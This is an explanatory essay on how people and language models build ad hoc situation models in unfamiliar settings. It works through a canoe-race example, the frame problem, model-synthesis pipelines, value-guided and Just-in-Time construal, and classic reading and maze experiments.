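# Building situation models on the fly: how people and language models handle unfamiliar settings

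## What a situation model is and why unfamiliar settings call for one

A situation model is an internal representation of a particular state of affairs: who and what is in it, how the parts affect each other, and what would follow from an action. Psychologists took up the term in the 1980s to explain how readers understand a text. Cognitive scientists now also use it to explain how people manage in new circumstances, and AI researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, do something similar. The answer matters for predicting how a language model will behave in settings unlike those in its training and testing.

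Suppose a friend invites you to an informal canoe race this afternoon and asks whether you want Billy or Elaine as your partner. You know neither of them, so your friend tells you how they have done. This morning Billy and Alice beat Carmen and David. Yesterday Elaine and Alice beat the same pair, even though Elaine had one of the older oars. Billy and Elaine have each won once, with the same partner and against the same opponents, but the older oar probably slowed Elaine's boat, so she is either stronger than Billy or tried harder. Then your friend remembers that Elaine pulled a shoulder muscle last night. Yesterday's win is still good evidence of her strength, but it is now a poor predictor of how she will row this afternoon, and Billy becomes the safer choice. The race is adapted from an example in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins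 and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments also included a tug-of-war with a pulled shoulder.

By the end of that conversation you have a situation model of this race. It is also an ad hoc model, meaning that you built it to answer a single question and included only what seems relevant, so it leaves out the colour of the canoes. You built it using a stored world model, which is your lasting knowledge of how a domain works. You already knew that strong people row faster, injuries weaken people, and racers sometimes slack off. A situation model need not be ad hoc. For example, someone reading a long novel maintains one for hundreds of pages with no particular question in mind.

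Psychologists similarly distinguish schemas from situation models. A schema of a restaurant visit contains the usual props, roles and order of events, while a situation model represents a particular visit, such as one with a certain companion on a certain Thursday. In *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) describe schemas as types and situation models as tokens, and add that people use schemas to build situation models.

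A learned habit, by contrast, maps a familiar cue directly to a response, without representing the situation. One such habit is to pick whoever won most recently. This takes almost no effort, and in a league you have watched for years it may work as well as careful thought, but it can't take account of the oar or the shoulder. The dispute over how much of behaviour works this way is old. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, contrasted reflex theorists with a camp who held that an event's effect depends on how the organism represents it.

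For machines, the extreme case of a habit is a lookup table. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the move sequence in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it is unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. They think the important question is often whether good performance could carry over to cases outside the test.

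People in unfamiliar settings can't rely on stored responses, because nobody can store one for every race that might take place. Weighing everything one knows before each decision is also impractical. Wong and colleagues point out that this often requires a prohibitive amount of computation, and that it is wasteful because only a small part of a person's knowledge is likely to matter on any one occasion. A fixed model of rowing, designed in advance, is consistent and takes little computation to use, but it has no variable for a pulled shoulder unless its designer thought to include one. Building a small model on the spot avoids all of these problems, but whatever the builder leaves out cannot affect the answer.

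The argument is weaker for a reasoner with a great deal of experience. A language model's training text can include a large share of all public text, which describes many races, injuries and bad oars. With enough learned habits, the system might answer most questions as if it had a situation model. Only situations that those habits don't cover can show whether it has one.

### Where the idea comes from

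In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the nervous system carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of the organism's own possible actions. He split prediction into three steps: a person translates an outside process into symbols, works on the symbols to reach new ones, and translates the result back into the world. His favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum closely follows the water level at a given place. A model has to work like its object only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", and it is bound to break down somewhere else. Models are useful because testing one is easier than testing the real thing. For example, an engineer can test a bridge in thought without sending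 a train over it.

Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models came more than 25 years after Craik's and began independently, as an account of how people understand discourse. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), Craik thought that people reason with verbal rules, whereas in the later theory they reason with mental models, by envisaging the possibilities a description allows. A mental model's structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives an example with five objects. A, B and C stand in a row from left to right, with D in front of A and E in front of C. Anyone who lays the objects out this way can see that D is to the left of E, without being told so or using a rule about "left of".

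The term "situation model" comes from Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, who in 1983 distinguished three levels at which a reader represents a text. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) describes these levels. The surface level holds the exact words. The textbase holds the meaning as a network of propositions, independent of the wording. The situation model holds the situation the text describes, represented separately from the text and connected to what the reader already knows.

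Rewording "Elaine won although she had an older oar" as "Despite an older oar, Elaine won" changes the surface wording but not the propositions. "Elaine is probably strong" shares neither the wording nor the propositions of the original, yet it belongs to the same situation. A reader can also grasp the wording and propositions of a text without forming a situation model. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe someone who reads a passage on the valves of the heart and forms a correct textbase, but does not connect it with the layout of the chambers. That reader may be able to recite the passage and say that it was about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions. Kintsch and Rawson use the levels to distinguish kinds of information, and do not claim that the mind stores each level separately.

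The shift in 1983 was larger than it now looks, because until the early 1980s, as Zwaan and Radvansky recall, many and perhaps most cognitive psychologists took understanding a text to mean building a representation of the text itself. A passage they reprint shows why such a representation is not enough. Two Danish fishmongers come to blows. One of them, Anders, has a cousin in prison. Anders once lived in Italy. His wife lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence connects to the one before, but together they don't describe a single situation.

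Zwaan and Radvansky also list the dimensions along which a reader connects events: time, space, cause, goals and persons. In the canoe race, time separates yesterday's win from last night's injury, space places the crews on the same water, and cause links the oar to the boat's speed. Goals include your wish to win and each racer's choice of effort. Persons are the individuals this information is about, so the reader understands that "she" and "the one with the bad shoulder" both refer to Elaine. With each new clause, the reader builds a small current model and links it to the relevant parts of the model so far, which Zwaan and Radvansky call updating. They do not think every use of language requires a situation model. A proofreader, for example, checks spelling word by word and may do the job better without picturing what the text describes.

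### What counts as unfamiliar

Almost every sentence is new in some trivial way, so novelty has to mean more than the absence of an exact match. A case is out of distribution for a system when it differs in a relevant way from the cases in that system's training or testing, so the same case can be out of distribution for one system and not for another. Human participants consistently said that the biathlon vignettes written by Wong and colleagues were unfamiliar, but the vignettes may have been less unfamiliar to the language models in the same study. Training and testing can also cover different situations. A developer may never have tested a system on a situation that appeared thousands of times in its training text, or may have tested it extensively on something its training barely covered.

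Four kinds of novelty make different demands.

- New wording leaves the underlying situation as it was. Wong and colleagues gave their canoe races the same causal structure as an older set of tug-of-war problems: a lasting strength and a varying effort together decide who wins. Research papers had published the tug-of-war problems widely, and the canoe version could not have been in any model's training data. A reasoner who has grasped the structure should carry it across.
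- New combinations put known parts together in an arrangement nobody has met. You know about old oars and about former school rowers, but perhaps you have never had to set one against the other.
- New variables add something the original description had no place for. In one of their experiments Wong and colleagues asked participants to invent sports commentary that would change a prediction. It brought in energy drinks, injuries and a newcomer with hardly any hours on the water.
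- New rules change how the parts work. If your friend says that the prize goes to the crew whose time comes closest to a number drawn from a hat, strength stops being an advantage, and most of what you know about races becomes a source of error.

The list is ordered roughly from easier to harder for a reasoner who relies on stored knowledge, but an odd phrasing can add more difficulty than an extra variable.

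### Four tests

The claim that a person or a machine has a situation model means little unless some result could count against it. Four tests can produce such results, and a reasoner may pass some and fail others.

The reasoner assembles a situation model for the occasion. A fan who always backs the former school rower may be right about Alice without building a model, because the fan had settled on that answer before hearing the question. To test for assembly, we can change the setting and see whether the model's structure changes with it. In the canoe race, effort varies from one heat to the next, whereas in the biathlon vignettes shooting accuracy varies. A reasoner who still talks about effort in the biathlon has carried over an old model.

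A situation model is selective, containing what bears on the question and little else. Selection is hard because no single test identifies what is relevant. In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, the relevant point in time is the most recent event, while a goal stays relevant until someone meets it, however long ago it came up.

When a fact in a situation model changes, only the conclusions that depend on it change. Elaine's shoulder lowers her chances today but doesn't alter yesterday's result or Billy's strength. Johnson-Laird observes that in orthodox logic, extra premises never remove a valid conclusion, whereas people drop one when a fact contradicts it.

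A situation model should also let you answer questions you didn't foresee when you built it. If you built one to choose a partner, you should be able to use it to judge how hard Elaine tried yesterday, or who would win if Billy raced Carmen alone. For each vignette, Wong and colleagues asked eight linked questions: three about a lasting trait such as strength, three about something that varied between matches, and two about future matches. The answers should fit together if they come from one model, but there is no particular reason to expect this if they come from separate habits.

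### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, over an enormous amount of text so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. To produce text, the system picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats the process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats this one procedure as a way to learn both how a world changes and how to act in it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, attributes these systems' extensive world knowledge to training on internet text, but also reports that their predictions get considerably worse as they simulate further ahead.

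That knowledge is a stored world model, held in the weights. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed throughout a conversation, so anything the system represents about this afternoon's race has to be somewhere else. Your friend's remarks are in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. This text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers per token into another. These numbers are the network's internal activity, which researchers can record and alter.

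Li and colleagues propose two criteria for deciding whether a neural network contains a model of the world. A simple function must recover the state of the world from the network's internal activity, and no equally simple function may recover it from the input, since otherwise the network has added nothing. They use the term "world model", but their opening example is a situation model because it represents one current state of affairs, the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a room's floor plan. The training method alone does not show whether a network has a situation model. Li and colleagues cite evidence of map-like activity in navigation agents whose training method included no explicit model.

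A language model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token joins the context window and feeds into the next prediction, so the text can hold partial results. Craik similarly noted that paper lets people do calculations they could never do in their heads. A situation model might therefore exist in the language model's internal activity, in its written text, partly in both, or not at all.

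Next-token probabilities offer a simple way to check a language model's situation model. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used short stories in which one character moves an object that another character had put somewhere, sometimes without the other's knowledge. They then compared the models' probabilities for the two locations after an unfinished sentence such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". In general, the models became accurate on plain facts earlier in training than on characters' false beliefs. The character who moves the object always knows where it is, but even the best model, Olmo2 13B, changed its prediction of where that character would look depending on what the other character knew and whether the sentence contained the word "thinks". Rivière and colleagues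 call such situation models partially coherent. Olmo2 13B, with 13 billion weights, is small compared with the leading systems of 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence about theirs.

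## Theories of how a model is assembled for a single occasion

When you compared Billy with Elaine, you considered a pulled shoulder and an old oar and ignored the colour of the canoes. You had no rule beforehand for which facts to use. The colour could have mattered if, for instance, the organisers had painted the leaky boats red. Almost anything a person knows could be relevant to some question, so a theory of how people assemble a situation model has to explain how they find the few things that matter without first examining everything else.

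### The frame problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, a name they took from a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met in 1969 while trying to describe the effects of actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the puzzle with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object also changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving leaves colour alone, that painting leaves position alone, and so on for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. With 100 actions and 100 properties, that comes to almost 10,000 extra rules. Logicians have since more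 or less solved this technical problem by finding compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

The philosophers' version of the frame problem is harder. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, along with any spoon in it, but the teapot hasn't. Checking every belief would take far too long if the robot knew as much as a person does, but if it updates only its beliefs about the cup and the cupboard, it loses track of the spoon. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is now clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here. The robot must recognise the context to know which features are relevant,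 but it can recognise the context only by relevant features, which it must pick out in some wider context.

Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that settling for a rough cut-off doesn't solve it, even if we accept mistakes that people also make, such as forgetting a spoon, because the original question was where to put the cut-off. Fast retrieval doesn't answer that question either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the problem.

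### Assembling a model with a language model

Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a cognitive scientist and philosopher now at Yale, proposed in his 2023 doctoral dissertation that the mind solves each task by building a small model for it. Wong and colleagues, including Brooke-Wilson, turned the proposal into a working program. They call any such system a model synthesis architecture. The system begins with model synthesis, in which it selects the relevant variables and their dependencies and assembles them into an ad hoc model. It then reasons in that model.

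They start from an ideal reasoner. Let A be the answer and K everything the reasoner knows. The ideal reasoner would compute P(A | task, K), the probability of each possible answer given the task and all of that knowledge. Since this is usually intractable, they replace it twice:

P(A | task, K) ≈ P(A | task, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

K′ is the small part of K that the reasoner brings to mind, and M is the ad hoc model built from it. The reasoner can make a mistake at either step. If you never think of Elaine's shoulder, K′ is incomplete. You might also think of it but build a model in which last night's injury slowed her in yesterday's race, in which case K′ is fine but M is wrong.

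Many different models could stand in for M. In the theory, the reasoner generates several candidates and keeps the one that seems likely to be most useful, for example by weighing how accurate each candidate's answers are likely to be against the effort of computing them. The program has five stages, and Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, carries out the first four.

1. Parse. The language model translates each observation and each question into a line of code. "Billy and Alice beat Carmen and David" becomes a condition that the finished model will have to satisfy. The code refers to quantities, such as a crew's speed, that nobody has defined yet. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, had already used language models to translate sentences into code of this kind, but there the sentences usually referred to a model that was already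 in place.
2. Retrieve background. The language model writes out in English what the description leaves unsaid, for instance that strength varies widely between athletes and that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. Draw a dependency graph. The language model lists the variables and which of them depend on which. A rower's speed depends on strength and effort, and the result depends on the speeds of both crews. The researchers added this stage because it made the final code more faithful to the English description, and they expect better language models to need it less.
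4. Write a probabilistic program, which is computer code that states how uncertain quantities depend on each other. This code defines everything that the parse left undefined. One such program multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 0.7 from the moment of a shoulder injury onwards, and another multiplied it by 1.3 after an energy drink.
5. Infer. A general algorithm, which contains no information about canoes, works out the answers from the program.

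At the parsing and background stages, the language model also scores several candidates, and the system keeps only the highest-scoring one. For the program, the system keeps the first candidate that runs and returns results. The pipeline doesn't calculate expected accuracy or weigh it against effort, so it only roughly approximates the quantity at the centre of the theory.

### A worked example

Suppose you think that a rower called Fay is strong with probability 0.8. Strong rowers lose 20% of their races and weak rowers lose 70%. Fay loses. You can update your belief about her strength by rejection sampling, the method in the last stage of the pipeline, which means running the model many times and discarding every run that contradicts what you know. In 1,000 imagined races, Fay is strong in 800 and loses 160 of those. She is weak in the other 200 and loses 140. You keep only the 300 races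 she lost. She is strong in 160 of them, so your belief that she is strong falls to about 0.53.

Then you hear that her oar broke. With a broken oar, a strong rower loses 70% of the time and a weak one 90%. Of the same 1,000 imagined races, she now loses 560 as a strong rower and 180 as a weak one. You keep those 740 races, and your belief that she is strong is 560/740, or about 0.76. The defeat barely lowers your belief because even a strong rower would probably lose with a broken oar.

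A fixed model that contains only strength and results gives 0.53 no matter what you hear about the equipment. You could change its loss probabilities by hand, but then you would be doing the model synthesis yourself.

Adding the oar also changes the answers to other questions. Suppose nobody mentions the oar, but you know that oars break in one race out of ten. Fay's defeat then raises the probability of a broken oar from 0.10 to about 0.22. If you then learn for certain that she is strong, it rises to 0.28, and if you learn for certain that she is weak, it falls to about 0.13. Strength and broken oars are unrelated until you know she lost, after which evidence for one explanation weakens the other. The answers are consistent because they all come from one model.

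A program's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong if the program is wrong. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, one piece of commentary described a canoeist, Quinn, as a newcomer to the sport. The language model retrieved the sensible idea that an inexperienced racer is probably less strong. But the program defined an inexperienced racer as anyone whose strength and effort both fall below fixed thresholds, so once Quinn counts as inexperienced, it treats it as certain that he is weak and making little effort.

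The system also had trouble with time. At first, it could not make sense of a remark that someone was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4. It could do so only after the researchers gave it an example of code for "before" and "after". They judged that it could often rearrange the parts it had seen in its example programs but struggled to invent new ones. This is a serious limit for a theory about unfamiliar settings, because some of them require new parts.

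The pipeline partly answers the frame problem. Nobody had to write down which facts are relevant in which contexts, so it avoids Dreyfus's regress of contexts. The language model has learned from text that oars affect speed and that shoulders affect strength, which is often enough to retrieve the relevant facts. But the pipeline doesn't explain how the language model does this, and it doesn't guarantee that the spoon won't be left out. The researchers propose that people also retrieve relevant knowledge through learned statistical associations, and then reason about it in something like a program. One could accept the proposal about retrieval and reject the one about programs. Their evidence for the programs is that people's judgments were closer overall to the full pipeline's than to those of the language model alone.

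### What a small model may leave out

How much accuracy does a reasoner lose by ignoring something? Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, treat a person's causal knowledge as one enormous network of variables. If P stands for the probabilities that this full network gives and P* for those of a smaller one, the best small network is the one that minimises

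KL(P ‖ P*) + cost(P*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the small network's answer is from the full network's. The penalty can be a fixed amount for each variable. Some variables can be left out without changing the answer. If you already know how fast each crew rowed, knowing the state of their oars doesn't help you work out who won, because oars affect the result only through speed.

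Other omissions make a model less accurate but may still be worthwhile. Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and you wonder whether she has her bicycle with her. The gloves suggest that she is going cycling, but perhaps she has just lost her usual pair. In one version of the example, the full network gives a probability of 0.67 that she has the bicycle, and a network that omits the lost gloves gives 0.96, which is far too high. If people decide by imagining a single case drawn at random from their model and answering accordingly, they would be right about 56% of the time with the full network and about 66% with the smaller one, because the exaggerated probability makes them choose the likelier answer more often. Averaged over all the versions that Icard and Goodman tried, the smaller network did slightly worse, losing 0.024 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Its advantage in Mary's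 case depends on their assumption about how people decide, because someone who always picked the likelier answer would choose the same one with either network.

The weakness of this approach is that almost any omission looks rational if the theorist sets a high enough penalty for complexity. Icard and Goodman show this with a problem about predicting the weather from earlier days. At one penalty, the best model keeps between one and three past states, depending on how persistent the weather is. At a higher penalty, it never keeps more than one. A fairer test compares two omissions that reduce the penalty equally. Experimenters had found that people tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but consider them when they diagnose a cause from an effect. Icard and Goodman calculated that, if the effect has a 5% chance of happening by itself, ignoring the alternative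 loses less than 0.36 bits on average in prediction and about 0.92 in diagnosis. So people leave out the alternative where doing so harms their estimates less. The support is weaker if the loss is measured in good decisions instead of bits, because prediction then suffers more than diagnosis in some versions of the problem.

### Value-guided construal

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar trade-off to planning. In the classic account by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a chess player represents the whole board and saves effort by examining only some sequences of moves. Ho and colleagues think that people also save effort by changing what they represent, for example by considering only a few of the pieces. They call this simplified representation of a task a construal, and they call their theory value-guided construal.

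In this theory, a task is a collection of causes and effects, and a construal is a selection from them. You work out the best plan for the simplified task, but you have to carry it out in the real one. For example, you might want to drag a coffee table across the living room. If your construal leaves out the couch, your plan may look perfect until you back into it. The value of a construal is therefore

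value = (how well the resulting plan does in the real task) − (number of effects in the construal)

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example from driving. A driver who wants to pass the car ahead should represent that car and the one in the passing lane, because ignoring the second could lead to a crash. Representing anything that would not improve the plan only adds complexity.

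The main test used mazes, with one point deducted for each step and one for each obstacle represented. An obstacle is worth representing if knowing about it saves more than one step. Even a wall far from the best route can be important, because overlooking it may make a worse route look shorter.

Ho and colleagues found the best construals by brute force. Their first mazes had seven movable obstacles, which allow 128 possible selections of obstacles to represent. The program made a plan with each selection and tested it in the real maze. Ho and colleagues say this procedure does not describe what happens in people's heads. They used it to find out what an ideal planner with limited capacity would represent, so that they could compare this with people's attention and memory. The two largely matched.

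People could not use this procedure themselves. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out the paradox that knowing exactly how well a simplification works requires comparing it with the full situation, which is the work the simplification was meant to save. The formula has this problem because it scores each plan in the real task, and Icard and Goodman's formula has it because it contains P. The number of candidate construals also doubles with every object, so a scene with 20 objects has more than a million.

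Researchers have proposed some solutions. A person could learn from experience which simplifications tend to work, but these lessons don't carry over easily to new tasks, where an ad hoc model is most needed. Or the person could look for the best plan within a time limit, but might spend that time on construals they later discard.

### Building the model while using it

In Chen and colleagues' Just-in-Time model, the reasoner starts with an almost empty representation and adds objects only when the imagined events are about to involve them. The reasoner repeats a loop of simulating, looking ahead, encoding and forgetting instead of searching for the best construal.

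In a maze, you begin by representing only yourself, the goal and the central walls, which are the same in every maze. You plan a route on this nearly empty map and follow it in your imagination. Before each step, you check the real maze for an obstacle in the next square. If there is one, you encode it, meaning you add it to your representation, and plan a new route from where you are. You may also forget obstacles you have not needed for a while. The construal is whatever you still represent when you reach the goal, so you arrive at it without comparing it with other construals.

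The same loop can predict where a ball will land after falling through a set of fixed bumpers. In this case, the simulation uses slightly random physics, and looking ahead means noticing any bumper within a small circle around the imagined ball.

With Just-in-Time planning, you may miss the best plan. If your first route is blocked, you go around the obstacle and may never find out what was on the other side of the maze. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes and scored several methods on the length of the route, the amount of search and the number of objects represented. They varied how heavily search and representation counted. Just-in-Time planning scored best under most of these weightings. Representing everything scored best when search counted heavily and representation counted little, presumably because someone who plans once does not have to replan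 at every surprise. A version of value-guided construal scored best only when search did not count and representation counted little. On average, the Just-in-Time model also represented fewer objects than value-guided construal.

In ordinary scenes, the two theories select nearly the same objects, so it is hard to tell which is right. Chen and colleagues therefore built scenes where the theories' predictions differ. In some, the ball is certain to hit a particular bumper, but the other bumpers are arranged so that it almost always lands in the bucket it would have reached anyway. Value-guided construal leaves this bumper out because it rarely changes where the ball lands, while the Just-in-Time model includes it because the ball hits it. In other scenes, the ball hits a bumper only about half the time, but lands in a different bucket whenever it does. Value-guided construal gives this bumper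 a lot of weight, whereas the Just-in-Time model includes it in only about half of its simulations. People's memory of these scenes matched the Just-in-Time model's predictions.

Mazes can also distinguish between the theories. Suppose two routes look equally good from the start, but a wall blocks one further along. In value-guided construal you always represent the wall, because overlooking it could ruin your plan, while in the Just-in-Time model you represent it only if you happen to try that route first.

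In value-guided construal, something is relevant if it affects the outcome, whereas in the Just-in-Time model, it is relevant if you encounter it while working out the outcome. In a canoe race, a headwind that slows both canoes equally can't change who wins, but you will probably think of it if you imagine the race stroke by stroke.

The Just-in-Time model works well partly because of the tasks it was tested on. The whole scene stays visible, objects affect each other only when they are close, and the instructions specify which object to follow. None of this holds for the canoe race. You can't find Elaine's shoulder by searching along a visible route, and if your friend had not mentioned it today, you would have had to recall it from memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar local search might work in memory and in logical reasoning, but they tested only scenes that people could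 see. The pipeline of Wong and colleagues can retrieve things that are out of sight, but it finishes the model before drawing any inferences, so it can't detect partway through that something is missing.

### Revising the model through interaction

In the examples so far, the reasoner knew how the world worked and had to decide what to include in the model. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) consider settings where the rules are unknown. They use the term "world model induction" for inferring and revising a model through interaction. Their paper is a proposal that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment on how people do this.

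They distinguish several levels of knowledge. At the bottom is an instance world model, which represents one particular environment, such as a mental map of New York City. Above it are abstract world models, which hold more general knowledge, such as how physical objects behave, and which remain useful when you move to another city. In the terms used here, the abstract models are stored world models. An instance model is close to a situation model, although a map of a city can last for years. If e stands for the observations, Ω₁ for the instance model, and Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on for the increasingly abstract ones, then

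P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × P(Ω₂ | Ω₃) × …

A model of a new environment is probable if it predicts what you have observed and fits your general knowledge. That knowledge supplies the priors, the probabilities you assign to each model before you see any evidence. Without informative priors, a few observations would be compatible with far too many models.

Suppose you arrive at a regatta with four crews, and nobody explains the rules. From general knowledge you are 95% sure that the fastest crew gets the prize, and you leave 5% for a rule unrelated to speed, such as drawing a number from a hat. Then the slowest crew gets the prize. If speed decides, this happens only by mistake, say 1% of the time, whereas under the hat rule it happens 25% of the time. The probability of the hat rule rises from 5% to about 57%. If the slowest crew gets the next prize as well, it reaches 97%. Two races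 are enough to overturn a strong expectation, but no number of races would have been enough if you had given the hat rule no chance at the start.

You can also choose what to observe. Ying and colleagues draw on research that compares children to scientists, who act in ways that help them decide between hypotheses. At the regatta, you could persuade the fastest crew to rest halfway. If it comes in last and still gets the prize, the prize probably isn't awarded for speed.

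You can use the equation to compare models you are already considering, but not to come up with them. Comparing every possible model would be as hopeless as reasoning over everything you know. Ying and colleagues also note that a learner has to decide which parts of its older models apply in the new domain. This is the frame problem again, applied to general knowledge instead of particular facts.

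### Stored cases and rules of thumb

Perhaps people mostly don't build models at all. According to this rival view, someone predicting a race recalls a similar one and expects a similar result, or uses a rule of thumb such as picking the latest winner. Real people have little time and limited memory, whereas the classical ideal of rational choice, as Hertwig and Kozyreva observe in *Bounded Rationality*, requires a decision maker with unlimited cognitive resources for forming mental models.

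Ho and colleagues don't offer value-guided construal as an account of what people do step by step. If they did, this objection would refute it. The objection is weaker against the Just-in-Time model, which is itself a rule of thumb in which people look where the simulation is heading and add whatever is in the way. Both sides therefore accept that people take shortcuts, but they disagree about whether a shortcut typically produces the answer itself or only determines what goes into the model that produces it.

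A new variable, such as a broken oar, helps to tell these theories apart. Suppose you have never seen an oar break, and you look for the most similar case in your memory. You could pick an ordinary canoe race, which has the same boats and water, or a bicycle race in which the favourite had a flat tyre. The bicycle race is the better guide, but to choose it you have to see that a flat tyre and a broken oar both slow an athlete down without showing that the athlete is weak. If you can see that, you already know most of what a model of the canoe race would contain.

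Another test is to ask linked questions. In Fay's case, learning that she is strong makes a broken oar more likely. Separate rules for judging strength and equipment would not normally produce this pattern in an unfamiliar setting.

Ho and colleagues also considered a related alternative, that people represent the whole maze and search through possible routes, noticing some obstacles more than others only as a by-product of the search. They compared their theory, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors, including two kinds of search, a measure based on which places tend to follow which, and simple distances. Value-guided construal still helped to explain the results after they accounted for all ten. However, none of the ten involved recalling a similar maze from earlier in the experiment, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether people use stored cases.

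The researchers who favour ad hoc models don't claim that people always build them. Wong and colleagues suggest only that people reason this way "at times". Chen and colleagues give the example of planning a route through your home town, where past trips may bring a useful set of landmarks to mind before you simulate anything. They expect people in familiar situations to combine such knowledge with looking ahead. None of these theories includes a step for recognising that a situation is unfamiliar enough to need a new model. Someone who mistakes the hat-rule regatta for an ordinary one will bet on the fastest crew out of habit, and may not start to build a model until the prize goes to another crew.

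## Experiments on how people read, plan and predict

Psychologists can't observe a situation model directly, so they infer its contents from what people remember, how quickly they respond, where they look and what they predict. Errors are especially informative because someone who remembers the situation but not the words makes different mistakes from someone who remembers the words.

### Remembering the situation and losing the words

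In 1972 John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks had people listen to sentences and later say which ones they had heard. One sentence, which Zwaan and Radvansky reprint, described three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Many listeners wrongly thought they had heard a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. When the sentence they heard put the turtles beside the log, people rarely made this mistake.

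The test sentence replaced "them" with "it" in both cases, so memory for wording can't explain the difference. The propositions also changed in the same way, and only the spatial layout differed. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the new sentence describes the same scene. If the turtles are beside the log, the new sentence puts the fish in a different place.

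Later work suggests that the effect is conditional. Jahn (2004) used the same method in four experiments. In the first, he reproduced the original result only when the text signalled that the spatial relation had causal relevance, as it would if the fish were about to tip the log over. In the others, he gave people a task that made them consider this relevance, and they built spatial models of both spoken and written texts, more reliably when the text was easier to take in. In a Bulgarian replication, Rachev (2025) found no significant effect, but a replication database classes that outcome as uninformative. People probably work out the layout of what they read about only when it seems to matter, as one would expect if situation models are selective.

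A reader's stored world model also affects how much they take from a text. In a 1989 study that Zwaan and Radvansky describe, children read about a soccer match. Third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in the text, while seventh-graders who knew little about it recalled 42%, even though the older children had better verbal skills. Zwaan and Radvansky think the third-graders could build a situation model from knowledge they already had. These children may also have been better at guessing what a soccer report would contain, and recall scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

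Other experiments test readers partway through a story. In 1987 Arthur Glenberg, Marion Meyer and Karen Lindem had people read about a man who either puts on a sweatshirt or takes it off before going jogging. The story then follows him around a lake without mentioning the sweatshirt again. Readers recognised the word "sweatshirt" faster if he was wearing it. Both versions mention the sweatshirt once, at the same point in the text, so the difference must come from whether the man still has it with him.

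Changes of time, place and goal have similar effects. Rolf Zwaan found in 1996 that people read "an hour later" more slowly than "a moment later", and then took longer to recognise something mentioned before the jump. In experiments by Daniel Morrow and colleagues in the 1980s, people memorised the plan of a building and then read about someone walking through it. They responded fastest when asked about objects in the room the character had just reached. Readers also retrieve a character's unfinished goal more easily than an achieved one.

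These results fit the idea that readers update a model as the story moves on, but a faster response shows only that something is easier to retrieve. Nearly all the research up to 1998 also examined one dimension at a time, as Zwaan and Radvansky complained, although a real change of scene often alters the time, place and people at once.

### Planning a route through a maze

In most reading experiments, researchers have only a rough idea of what the reader should represent. The maze experiments of Ho and colleagues are more exact, because value-guided construal predicts, before anyone takes part, how likely each obstacle is to be in a person's construal.

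In the first experiment, 161 people used arrow keys to move a blue dot to a goal in 12 mazes. The obstacles around the central walls changed from maze to maze. After each maze, participants saw the obstacles again one at a time and rated how aware of each they had been. They generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that, according to the theory, an efficient planner would represent.

To test whether people simply notice the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues ran a version with 162 people in which the obstacles vanished at the first step but still blocked the way. Participants therefore had to plan the whole route beforehand. The theory still predicted their ratings, which were collected after only two steps on half of the trials.

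People's ratings of their own past awareness are weak evidence, so another experiment tested memory directly. Its four mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 participants saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and said which had been in the maze. Both their accuracy and their confidence followed the theory's predictions.

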